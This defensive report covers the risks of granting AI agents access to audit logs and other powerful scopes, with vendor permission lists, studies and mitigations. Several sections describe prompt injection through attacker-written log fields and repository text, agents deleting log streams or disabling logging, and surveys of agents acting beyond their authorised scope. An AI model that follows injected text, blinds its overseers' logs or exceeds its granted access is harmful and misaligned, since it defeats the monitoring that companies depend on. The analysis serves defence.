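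Security settings rarely offer a way to propose a change for review, as a pull request does for code. The Vercel and Microsoft permissions in the table have no propose-only version. GitHub has something close for its rules on who may start a workflow. In *evaluate mode*, a new rule blocks nothing, but administrators can see which runs it would have blocked.

For other settings, a company can give the agent read access and have a person make the change. The agent that tried to help one customer sign in could then have recommended turning off two-factor authentication for every customer, but not done it itself. An administrator could have reset that one customer's sign-in method instead.

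## What can go wrong when an agent can read audit logs?

An *audit log* is a service's record of who did what and when. A company can use it to find out, for example, which agent turned off a sign-in rule. An agent that can only read this log can't change settings, but it may learn more about the company's staff and defences than most employees know.

Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* explains that each entry has an actor, an action, the entity it affects, and a context. The table simplifies Slack's sample entry for a user signing in.

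| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 16 March 2018, 15:32 UTC |
| Actor | Charlie Parker, bird@slack.com |
| Action | user_login |
| Entity | Charlie Parker's account |
| Context | The organisation Birdland, Chrome on a Mac, and an IP (network) address |

### Which scopes open the log?

The vendors' documentation describes these read scopes:

| Service | Scope | What an agent can read |
|---|---|---|
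| Microsoft Entra | AuditLog.Read.All | Sign-ins and changes to the directory |
| Microsoft 365 | AuditLogsQuery.Read.All | Audit records from all services |
| Okta | okta.logs.read | The System Log |
| Google Workspace | admin.reports.audit.readonly | Activity in about 40 applications, including Gmail, Drive and Meet |
| Slack | auditlogs:read | Users' actions across an Enterprise organisation, but not message content |
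| GitHub | read:audit_log | Actions by an organisation's members, including changes to code and permissions |

The agent can also read about events from before it was connected. GitHub keeps most entries for 180 days, and Slack's records can go back to March 2018.

An agent may be able to read a log without any of these scopes. Microsoft lists Directory.Read.All as a more powerful alternative for reading directory changes. Log access can also come with a broader role. Netskope, a security company, asks customers to give its product at least Okta's Read Only Admin role, which covers the System Log as well as user profiles, API tokens and administrators' roles.

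### What can an agent learn from the log?

Logs can help an intruder choose a target. MITRE ATT&CK's *Log Enumeration* (2023), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that logs can reveal accounts, security software and other machines on the network. Intruders may also watch the logs to follow the company's response and change their tactics.

Some entries also show which programs have powerful permissions. When an app does something in Slack, the entry lists the app's scopes. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a token's scopes among the fields the log records. An agent with log access can't use those permissions, but if its findings leak, an intruder would know which program's token to steal.

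The log also records what ordinary staff do. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists events for opening a document, joining or leaving a call, and looking at a public channel without joining it. From these events and their times, an agent could work out when someone starts work, how long her calls last and what she reads. An entry showing that she joined a channel for new parents could reveal family news she hasn't told her manager.

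An agent that uses audit logs to locate an employee could wrongly report that they are working from abroad. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, entries include the country where an action took place and, optionally, an IP address. Google's *Admin SDK API . activities* cautions that an IP address may belong to a virtual private network instead of showing where the user is.

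Vendors already promote some of these uses. Google (2025) suggests that administrators use logs from its AI assistant, Gemini, to find heavy users who could share their expertise. The same records could identify staff who rarely use it. Improvado, which sells data-analysis software, advertises an agent that can find which teams use Google Meet least. Its sample data includes the number of emails each person sends.

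Some logs include what people wrote as well as what they did. Google's API can add "sensitive user-generated content" to entries for Chat, Workspace Studio and data-loss rules. Google lists only two scopes for this API, one for audit reports and one for usage reports, so a company can't use a separate scope to withhold that content.

Secrets can also get into a log by accident. If a service records the username from every failed sign-in, an employee who types her password in the username box leaves it in the log. Microsoft says that nobody can change or delete entries in its sign-in logs. This protects evidence, but it also means the password can't be removed, so she would have to change it.

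### Text that outsiders can write

People without an account can put text in some logs by trying to sign in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists attempted usernames, requested web addresses and browser descriptions among the fields an attacker can control. Reading these fields therefore exposes an agent to prompt injection. Many of the fields come from network logs, but Slack's sample audit log entry also includes a browser description.

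Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini act as a security analyst. In each test, they added misleading text to 120 synthetic log entries that recorded attacks. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so 68% of the time when there were no defences.

Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated trusted parts of the log misled the model in 96% of summaries without defences, and in 27% to 75% with them. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright, so someone reading only the summary might see no reason to investigate.

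GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The test also left out some dangers. The attackers couldn't revise their text after seeing the results, and the model had no tools, so the worst it could do was write a bad summary. An agent that can suspend accounts might be tricked into suspending them.

Researchers at the security company Tenable found a similar weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for Google's cloud customers. Text in a log entry could mislead the tool. Google has fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*.

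### Why is changing logging worse than reading logs?

Permissions that control what a service records and where it sends copies of the log are more dangerous than read scopes, which don't let an agent falsify the log. Slack's audit API, for example, has no operation for writing entries.

Many companies use a *log stream*, which continuously copies new audit log entries to another system, such as their security-monitoring software. Okta has a separate scope for creating and managing these streams, okta.logStreams.manage. On GitHub, programs with the admin:enterprise scope can create, change or delete streams. GitHub's limit of 15 such requests an hour wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a stream, which takes one request.

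An agent could use these permissions to stream the log to an outsider. The stream could continue after the company revoked the agent's token, as a webhook can. If the agent instead deleted the stream to the company's monitoring software, staff might receive no alerts about later misuse. They could still check GitHub's own log, but GitHub keeps records of Git events, such as code uploads, for only seven days.

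An agent might also stop a service from recording events. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) reports that the hacking group APT29 disabled auditing on selected Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing their email, and that moving a user to a cheaper licence can reduce logging. An agent that downgrades licences to save money could therefore reduce logging by accident.

If an agent leaks the log, the company still has its own copy to investigate, but if the agent turns logging off, the company may be unable to find out what anyone did with any other scope, such as adding a credential or exporting customer records. An administrator can turn logging back on but can't recover entries that the service never made. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft of its support cases because the intruder had left other logs intact.

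### Should a security agent be able to read the logs?

There is a good case for giving a security agent read access, because it can't investigate misuse without records and reading them doesn't change anything. Slack says its audit API can't determine whether an action was appropriate, so a person or another program has to judge. If nobody has time to read the log, refusing an agent access may leave misuse undiscovered.

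A narrow read scope can also be safer than the access it replaces. GitHub introduced read:audit_log so that programs could read the log without full administrator rights, according to its *Access the Audit Log REST API using scoped tokens* (2022).

Agents can help with investigations, but they miss a lot of evidence. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on logs from simulated attacks. The full collection has 16.4 million records, of which less than 0.07% relate to an attack. Each agent got three leads, only one of them from the attack, and had to write a report citing specific records. On average across eleven models, agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could support, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%.

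Finding part of an attack is much better than having nobody look, but a company shouldn't treat an agent's failure to find anything as proof that nothing happened. For simpler checks, such as raising an alert whenever someone appoints an administrator, the company can use ordinary monitoring software, which won't follow instructions in a username.

There is a strong case for letting an agent read audit logs if it investigates incidents for the security team and can't change logging or send what it reads to outsiders. There is little reason to give a general office assistant the same access, because it rarely needs the company-wide log, and any colleague who can question it might learn when another employee signed in or which files they opened.

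### When would a filtered or summarised log do?

A filtered log is enough when the company knows in advance which events matter. For example, an agent that checks whether staff share documents with outsiders may need only SharePoint's records. Microsoft's *AuditLogsQuery-SharePoint.Read.All* permission gives access to only those records.

Google and Slack let a program filter its audit log requests by details such as user or event type, but these filters don't limit what the scope allows, so an agent can leave them out and request everything. To enforce a filter, the company needs other software to fetch the log and pass the agent only the permitted entries. That software could also remove names, IP addresses and any text that outsiders wrote.

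An agent needs only a summary of the log to answer questions about totals, such as how many people use a product. Ordinary code should do the counting, because text in the raw log could mislead a language model that summarises it. Google's separate scope for usage reports can still expose figures for individual employees.

Filtering is riskier in an investigation because nobody knows beforehand which records will matter. Wang and colleagues compared reports based on all the logs with reports based only on records from the computers themselves. The share of attack actions with enough cited evidence fell by 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions covered in the full-log reports lost that support, even though the remaining records still contained enough evidence. The average hid most of this loss because the agents covered other actions instead. Some of the difference may be ordinary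 variation, since the agents started each investigation afresh.

### Who acted, Alice or her agent?

Even a complete log may not show whether a person or an agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that services often log an agent's API call exactly as if its user had made it. Suppose Alice's agent deletes a shared folder overnight and the log entry names only Alice. Her manager might blame her for the agent's mistake. An employee who deleted a folder on purpose could likewise blame her agent.

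Vendors have begun to add labels for agents:

| Service | What the log can record about an agent |
|---|---|
| GitHub | That the actor is an agent, which session it was in, and who started it |
| Google Workspace | The agent's name, type and ID, and its owner's email address |
| Microsoft Entra | The type of agent, in a field called agentType |
| Slack | That Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, acted for the user |

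These labels don't identify every agent. In Entra, Microsoft records an ordinary application as "notAgentic". If a company connects an AI agent as an ordinary application instead of giving it one of Microsoft's agent identities, the agent's actions will presumably get that label. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* adds that companies need to update their existing alerts to recognise the new agent types.

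A more general remedy is to issue tokens that identify both the user and the agent, so any service can record both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends this, but it may not be enough when several agents work together. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to a second, which calls an outside service. The log identifies the second agent but not the one that started the task. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

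An audit log can show whose authority an agent used, but not whether that person wanted the action. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that if a malicious document leads an agent to share a file, even a well-designed log attributes the action to the authority the user gave the agent. To find out why the agent shared the file, an investigator needs to see what the agent had read and what it had been asked to do.

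Some companies can now record the text of prompts and responses. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a preview feature that streams both for Copilot, its coding assistant. This could reveal the instruction that misled an agent, but it would also copy any password or private remark in a developer's prompt into the log. A company that keeps these records has more reason to restrict who can read them.

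## Which dangerous scopes do apps and agents receive, and which do platforms refuse?

There seems to be no public count of the scopes that companies' AI agents hold. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from studies of ordinary apps, which request permissions in much the same way, and from surveys of companies that use AI. The app studies show what developers request for programs whose code mostly determines their behaviour, and the surveys cover what agents do more than which scopes they have.

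### What do Microsoft 365 apps request?

For *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected data on third-party apps for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 of them in September 2025, but the listings don't include all of each app's permissions, so the researchers installed apps in a test tenant and read the permissions afterwards. This worked for only 432 apps. They added apps from the Teams and SharePoint stores and from their university's own tenant. After removing duplicates and unclear matches, they had 1,069 apps with both a description and a list of permissions.

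An administrator has the same difficulty as the researchers, because some of Microsoft's stores show an app's permissions before installation and others don't.

The apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. The most common permissions were modest, with 48% of apps requesting User.Read and 37% requesting openid, which is for signing in. Longo and colleagues say many apps request broad access to a whole tenant, but don't say how many. They also had to leave out thousands of apps whose permissions they couldn't read, and those apps may differ from the ones they studied.

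Four of the study's categories consist of AI products: 50 knowledge bases, 37 meeting assistants, 19 translation tools and 12 legal assistants. About 20% of the meeting assistants requested more than ten permissions. Almost 40% of the translation tools requested only one, while others that do similar work requested 10 to 20, so developers evidently make very different choices. A longer list isn't necessarily more dangerous, because many narrow permissions can be safer than a single broad one.

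### Is an unusual set of permissions excessive?

Longo and colleagues also looked for apps whose permissions don't fit their purpose. They used software to sort the apps into 24 groups, such as project management or e-learning, based on their descriptions, then applied three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions differed from the rest of their group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

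To show which permissions made an app stand out, the researchers gave each one a "surprise score". For a permission that the app requests, the score is

S = log(1/p) / log N,

where *N* is the number of apps in the group and *p* is the share of them that request the permission. In a group of 50, the score is 1 if no other app requests it, about 0.59 if five apps do, and about 0.18 if half of them do. An app can also score highly for not requesting something that most of its group requests.

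The score measures how rare an app's permissions are within its group, not how dangerous they are. TeamOrgChart, which draws organisation charts, got the maximum score for requesting "email", a basic sign-in permission that few apps in its group request. More worryingly, HubSpot and Applauz, which the study describes as notification tools, can read Teams conversations but looked normal because many other notification apps request the same access.

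The researchers then had GPT-5.2 compare the permissions of the most and least unusual apps with the apps' descriptions. It rated most of the unusual ones as coherent but risky, meaning the permissions suited the app's purpose but were too broad. For example, Mindomo needs somewhere to store its users' mind maps, but requests Files.ReadWrite.All. The model rated most of the least unusual apps as safe, so an unusual set of permissions is reasonable grounds for a closer look.

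The researchers also inspected eight of the flagged apps themselves. These were the clearest excesses:

- *monday.com*, a project management tool, requests UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All, which covers the methods that everyone in the company uses to prove their identity.
- *Officely*, which books desks, can add people to any chat in the company, remove them, and delete messages.
- *Vacation Tracker* can change every employee's calendar, and also requests permission to change mailbox settings.
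- *Seismic for Outlook*, a sales tool, can read the whole company directory.

Longo and colleagues say that six of the eight apps had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions support only these four. Of the other four, TeamOrgChart requested too little for its job, two requested permissions that cover only a particular team or chat, and Podio's broad permissions suited its work. The study didn't observe whether any app used the access it requested.

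### Do Google apps request too much?

In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace and judged that 50 (81%) requested more data than they needed. Two of the researchers independently worked out each app's needs from its description, then resolved their disagreements. The team chose the apps for variety, so 81% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole marketplace.

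Developers are only partly to blame for requesting more access than they need. An app or agent that collects travel plans from flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's mail, because Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations.

The study also recorded when the apps need data. Seven need it only during installation, 36 when the user does something, and 19 on a schedule. More than two-thirds therefore don't need access while the user is away, although an OAuth grant often provides it.

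### What do companies say about their agents?

In a survey published in October 2026, 70% of organisations said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The 70% could include organisations that now let an agent reschedule meetings by itself but still require human approval for other actions.

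Illumio sponsored the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. It sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

The survey also covered two dangerous classes of scope. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision, and 29% were comfortable letting it deploy code changes. These figures measure attitudes, so the share of companies that have given an agent such scopes could be higher or lower.

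Surveys also differ on how often agents overstep. In Illumio's survey, 24% said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have, and 24% said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. TechInformed reports a survey of 202 decision-makers for Cequence, another security company, in which 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. The Cequence survey covered only large organisations deploying or evaluating agents, and its question was broader, which may explain much of the gap.

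Some companies couldn't list their agents' scopes. In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organisations reported having 1 to 100 unsanctioned AI agents.

### What does Microsoft refuse to give an agent?

Microsoft is unusual in publishing a list of permissions that it refuses to give agents. The list is part of Entra Agent ID, a system that gives AI agents their own kind of identity. A company registers a *blueprint*, a template for one type of agent, and then creates agent identities from it.

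Microsoft blocks some permissions for agent identities, and even an administrator can't approve them. It explains that many powerful permissions rely on "a human administrator with careful intent", and that an agent that has them could unexpectedly delete users or change security settings.

In the first half of 2026, Microsoft's list included 59 Graph permissions, with separate markings for the delegated and application forms. The table sorts them into the five classes, though the sorting is a judgement and a few permissions could go in a different class. The last column gives examples of dangerous access that isn't on the list.

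| Class | Number blocked | Examples of blocked permissions | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and roles | 35 | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, User.ReadWrite.All | RoleManagementPolicy.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Billing | 0 | None | The Billing Administrator role |
| Bulk data | 14 | Files.Read.All, Sites.FullControl.All, Chat.Read.All | Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite |
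| Deployment and configuration | 10 | Domain.ReadWrite.All, Policy.ReadWrite.SecurityDefaults | Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess, SharePointTenantSettings.ReadWrite.All |
| Audit logs | 0 | None | AuditLog.Read.All, AuditLogsQuery.Read.All |

Well over half of the blocked permissions concern users, roles, groups and applications. This is a sensible priority, because privilege escalation could make the other blocks ineffective.

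Mail is the most surprising omission from the list of blocked permissions. Microsoft says an agent can have delegated Mail.Read because it covers only one user's data, which is reasonable. But the list also omits the application form, which opens every mailbox in the company, while blocking broad access to files and chats, which usually contain less text from strangers than mailboxes do.

Other entries look inconsistent. The list of blocked permissions includes DeviceManagementConfiguration.Read.All, which reads device settings, but not the ReadWrite version, which can also change them. It includes BitlockerKey.Read.All, which reads the recovery keys for encrypted disks, but not DeviceLocalCredential.Read.All, which reads the passwords of local accounts. A permission that isn't on the list may still be unavailable, so an administrator can't tell from the list alone whether it can be granted.

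### Which administrator roles can an agent hold?

Microsoft also limits which Entra roles an agent can have. It doesn't let agents hold the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator roles, or join groups that can hold Entra roles.

Microsoft's list of roles allowed for agents includes Billing Administrator, Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, although Microsoft says that agents can receive only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role". A company can therefore make an agent a SharePoint Administrator, even though it can't grant the agent the Sites.FullControl.All permission.

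Semperis, a security company, tested which roles it could assign to *agent users*, which are optional accounts that let an agent have a mailbox or join a Teams channel. It could assign only 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft labels "privileged". It could also assign several roles without the label that it considers just as dangerous in practice, including the Billing, Exchange and SharePoint roles. A company that relies on the label would miss these.

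### Which agents does the block cover?

The block covers agents that have an agent identity. Semperis explains that agents created with older versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry are ordinary service principals, which look like any other application to Entra.

Microsoft's limits on agent identities now cover more agents. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new Copilot Studio agent now gets an agent identity, and companies can't opt out. But the limits don't apply to another vendor's agent that connects as an ordinary application. With an administrator's approval, such an agent could receive the permission that monday.com requests, which Microsoft refuses to agent identities.

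*Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, says that agent identities can't ask a user for consent, so an administrator has to approve their delegated permissions beforehand. An assistant that shows an employee a consent screen for access to her mail is therefore probably running as an ordinary application, not under an agent identity.

Microsoft's default policy mainly restricts who can approve permissions for ordinary applications, leaving decisions about files, mail and chats to administrators. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, changes to this policy don't affect companies that wrote their own.

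Semperis reports that when an agent with an agent identity acts for a user, Entra rejects a request that includes a blocked delegated permission. The agent can still receive Mail.Read and Files.Read, which may give it access to the company's most sensitive documents if it acts for the finance director.

An agent user can also gain access without any scope by joining an ordinary security group, which gives it whatever access the group has. The block presumably doesn't help either if an agent works through an employee's signed-in browser, because the agent's requests reach the service under the employee's account.

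### What gaps did Compass Security find?

In a review of Entra Agent ID published in June 2026, the security company Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 Microsoft services and other resources to agent identities. Entra refused 97 and allowed 944.

Most of the allowed permissions are fairly harmless, but Compass Security considers six dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. One covers changes to applications, three cover privileged groups, and two cover assigning Entra roles. Some allow much the same damage as permissions that Microsoft blocks. For instance, Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets a program add credentials to applications.

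A blocklist is prone to this kind of gap because Microsoft keeps adding permissions to Graph, and each new one is available to agents unless someone blocks it. An allowlist would fail more safely, since agents couldn't receive a permission that someone forgot to list, but companies would have to wait for Microsoft to approve each new use.

The review found other gaps outside the Graph list:

- *Azure:* Compass Security saw no limits on the Azure roles an agent could hold, including Owner.
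- *Inherited permissions:* a company can approve permissions once for a blueprint, and its agents can then inherit them. They don't appear in the agent's own record, so an administrator who checks only that record may think the agent has less access than it does.
- *Ownership:* whoever owns a blueprint can control the agents created from it. If an ordinary employee owns the blueprint of a powerful agent, a thief who takes over that employee's account also gets the agent's access.

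Microsoft says that agents can't inherit the scopes it blocks, so inheritance hides permissions from reviewers but shouldn't get around the list.

Compass Security found that every blueprint could create new agent identities, even if nobody had visibly approved this. Nair (2026) reports in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* that from 4 November 2026, Microsoft requires an administrator to grant that permission explicitly.

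On the same date, Microsoft was due to start letting employees who aren't administrators register blueprints by default. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) also describes this setting, which administrators can turn off. A new blueprint has no access to company data until someone approves its permissions. But more employees will own blueprints, so administrators have more reason to check the owner before they approve powerful permissions.

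### How do Google and Okta handle risky scopes?

Unlike Microsoft's block, Google's policy on restricted scopes leaves room for approval. Google reviews the developers of public apps that request these scopes and can approve the requests. It classifies a scope as restricted based on the data involved, whether or not the program is an agent.

Google is stricter than Microsoft about mail. It classifies even gmail.metadata as a restricted scope, while Microsoft's list for agents includes no mail permissions. But Google's review of a developer doesn't establish whether a company's own agent needs the scope. It also can't make a grant narrower than Google's scopes allow, which was the main difficulty for the travel app in Li, Tian and Jin's study.

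Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* describes a feature that finds risky grants people have already made. It lists AI agents with excessive scopes, the application each agent can access, and the person who was using the browser at the time, who may not be the one who granted the scopes.

The feature relies on a plugin in company-managed browsers, so it would presumably miss a grant that an employee makes on her own laptop. It also doesn't remove the scopes. If the company manages the application, an administrator can reduce or revoke them in the application. Otherwise, Okta tells the administrator to ask the person who granted access to do it.

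*MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a similar Microsoft feature, released in preview in November, that helps administrators find agents with more permissions than they need in connected business applications. This could catch mistakes that a fixed list can't. For example, Microsoft's list allows delegated Mail.Read for any agent, including one that only books meeting rooms.

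However, Okta's first detection results can take two days to appear, and the data then updates only daily. This makes it more useful for removing unnecessary access in advance than for stopping a theft as quick as the one at Cloudflare.

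## What limits the damage when an agent needs a dangerous scope?

An agent that issues refunds must be able to move money, and one that sets up new staff must be able to create accounts. A company can't refuse these scopes outright, the way Microsoft refuses those on its blocklist, because the agent couldn't do its job without them. The company can still limit the damage in five ways: choosing a narrower scope, granting it for less time, calculating the smallest grant for each task, checking every call, and asking a person to approve.

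### Narrower scopes

In 2026, Microsoft added three permissions that each cover part of what a broader one allows:

| New permission | What it allows | Broader permission it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| User.Create | Creating accounts | User.ReadWrite.All |
| User.ReadUpdate.All | Reading and changing accounts, but not creating or deleting them | User.ReadWrite.All |
| AppRegistration.Create | Registering new applications | Application.ReadWrite.All |

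The AppRegistration.Create permission probably removes the most danger, because it lets an agent register applications for developers without a permission that also covers the credentials of every existing application. But when Office 365 IT Pros looked for AppRegistration.Create in August, Microsoft hadn't yet made it available in their tenant.

User.ReadUpdate.All helps less. The reference page *User.ReadUpdate.All* lists department among the details the scope covers, so the onboarding agent described earlier could still have moved the lawyer from Legal to Finance.

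A new, narrower permission doesn't limit an agent that still has the old, broad one. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed User.ReadWrite.All as the least privileged permission for creating a user. An agent approved that spring presumably keeps that permission until somebody replaces it. Office 365 IT Pros recommends assigning someone to watch for new permissions.

Some narrow credentials limit which records an agent can reach, such as Google's drive.file scope for documents and GitHub's fine-grained tokens for code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token and the repo scope. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only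 tools.

In one reported attack, text in a public repository led an agent to publish private code. A fine-grained token with read access to only that repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and someone who needs a new token for every task may well create one broad token instead. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

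Narrower scopes are dependable because the service rejects any request outside them, whatever the model does. They help most with users and roles, bulk data, and deployment, where vendors have divided some broad permissions into smaller ones. They help less with billing because a scope can't limit the size of a payment.

### Access for one task at a time

The Model Context Protocol recommends staged access, in which an agent starts with few scopes and requests others when a task needs them. For example, an agent might research software on the web in the morning and deploy code in the afternoon. If it doesn't get its deployment scope until the afternoon, a malicious web page can't make it deploy anything in the morning.

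The company also needs scopes gained this way to expire, or they will accumulate. GitHub can already give an application a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

Some evidence suggests that limiting an agent's actions to what its task requires doesn't have to interfere with useful work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them took actions beyond the user's request. One skill meant to graph the user's working sessions also sent the report to an outside Telegram account. The researchers rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut the excess actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. The researchers changed the skills' instructions and code, not OAuth scopes, so the result supports task-based limits in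 general more than any particular way of issuing tokens.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes choosing a company agent's permissions for each task. The agent's role would limit which permissions it could receive, a classifier would estimate which ones the task needs, and company policy would ban dangerous combinations. Noyan has published 600 sample tasks for testing such a system, but hasn't yet shown that it works.

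Staged access is most useful for powers an agent needs only occasionally, such as managing roles or releasing software. It also reduces the danger from abandoned agents and stolen tokens that a thief tries to use later. It does little against fast damage, since the thief at Cloudflare needed less than four minutes and the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds. It doesn't undo lasting changes, such as a new administrator account.

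A malicious instruction can also lead the agent to request the scope it lacks, so staged access depends on a person or program refusing requests that don't fit the task.

### MiniScope: calculating the smallest grant

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a program that calculates which scopes a task needs. It sits between an agent and the services it uses, and works in six steps:

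1. *Map the operations.* MiniScope takes from each vendor's documentation a list of which scopes permit which API operations.
2. *Build a hierarchy.* It places one scope below another if the higher one permits everything the lower one does and more. It ignores the names, which can mislead. In Google Calendar, events.readonly sounds broader than events.public.readonly but permits fewer operations.
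3. *Get a plan.* The agent lists the operations it intends to use for the user's request.
4. *Solve for the smallest grant.* MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers the plan at the lowest cost.
5. *Ask the user.* If the agent needs new scopes, the user can allow them always, once, or for the current session, or can refuse.
6. *Check each call.* MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It passes a call on to the service only if the user has granted a scope that covers it.

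The fourth step is an optimisation problem. Let *c*ᵥ be the number of operations that scope *v* permits, and let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimises the total cost

Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ,

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each operation in the plan.

For example, suppose the plan needs operations A and B. One scope permits five operations, including A but not B. Another permits six, including B but not A. A third permits eight, including both. The counts for the narrowest scope for each operation add up to 11, so MiniScope chooses the third scope, whose count is 8. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

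The cost MiniScope assigns to scopes is a weak measure of danger because it gives reading a calendar and deleting one the same weight. It also counts an operation twice if two selected scopes both permit it, so MiniScope may choose one broad scope over two overlapping scopes that permit less in total. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute a different measure.

The researchers tested MiniScope on ten applications: Google's mail, calendar, Drive and cloud storage; Outlook's mail and calendar; and Dropbox, Notion, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took, not counting the time a user spends deciding. A language model wrote the test requests because the researchers lacked a public collection of real ones.

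Calculating the scopes was more reliable than asking a language model to choose them. Commercial models found the smallest grant 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. The models did worst where scopes overlapped in complicated ways, as in Google Calendar.

Zhu and colleagues also used the method to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered, and found six with more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting mail, although the connector was advertised as read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector also had an unneeded optional scope for changing and deleting files. The vendors may have changed these connectors since.

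MiniScope is most useful for mail, files and calendars, where an agent may need to read for one task and delete for another. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent has to request a scope for deleting mail, which the user can refuse.

MiniScope can't stop an agent from misusing a scope that the user has already granted. If the user has allowed it to send mail, the agent can still send a confidential file to a stranger.

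### Checking each call

*Per-call authorisation* determines whether an agent whose scope allows refunds may issue a particular refund, given the amount and the customer. A program outside the model checks each call against written rules before the service receives it. ScopeGate does this for payments, and ChainCaps does it for the movement of data between tools.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends checking authorization at a gateway that every call must pass through, and refusing any call that no rule allows. A rule can depend on the user's role, the values in the call or the time of day. One might let a clinician reschedule appointments only for her own patients. AWS also offers a mode that records what the rules would have decided without enforcing them, so a company can find mistakes in the rules before they block anyone's work.

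Surapani and colleagues list seven things the checker needs to know to judge a call: who delegated the authority, the operation, its target, its exact values, the scope, the time or session, and where the content behind the request came from. For a refund, the checker would need to know whose payment it is and how much the company has already refunded. It has to get these facts from the company's own records, because an agent following a malicious instruction could supply false ones.

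*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that also controls what the agent reads. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent can do. The agent's builder can add a second policy, which can only narrow the first. The checker can allow a call, refuse it or hold it for someone to decide. It can also limit how many records a search returns, and remove or mask confidential fields before the model reads the reply.

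The researchers tested this on 71 tasks in simulated versions of the ticket systems Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, the answer contained a protected value, or the agent made a forbidden change. With only six written rules about handling data, four models failed in 57.6% of trials. Adding the checker reduced the failure rate to 0.2%.

The written rules cut the share of answers containing a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without them. A second model that reviewed the agents' answers didn't prevent this either, because it acted after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

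The checker also reduced how often agents fulfilled the user's request, from 79.1% of trials to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intentional, because some tasks asked for things the policy prohibited. The share of trials in which the agent did the permitted work safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The researchers chose tasks that should trigger the policy, so the results don't show how often a checker would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system.

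The remaining failures occurred because an agent can sometimes infer what a removed field contains. In four trials across the whole study, an agent with the checker worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched the hidden addresses for particular words and used the number of matches to learn what some of them contained.

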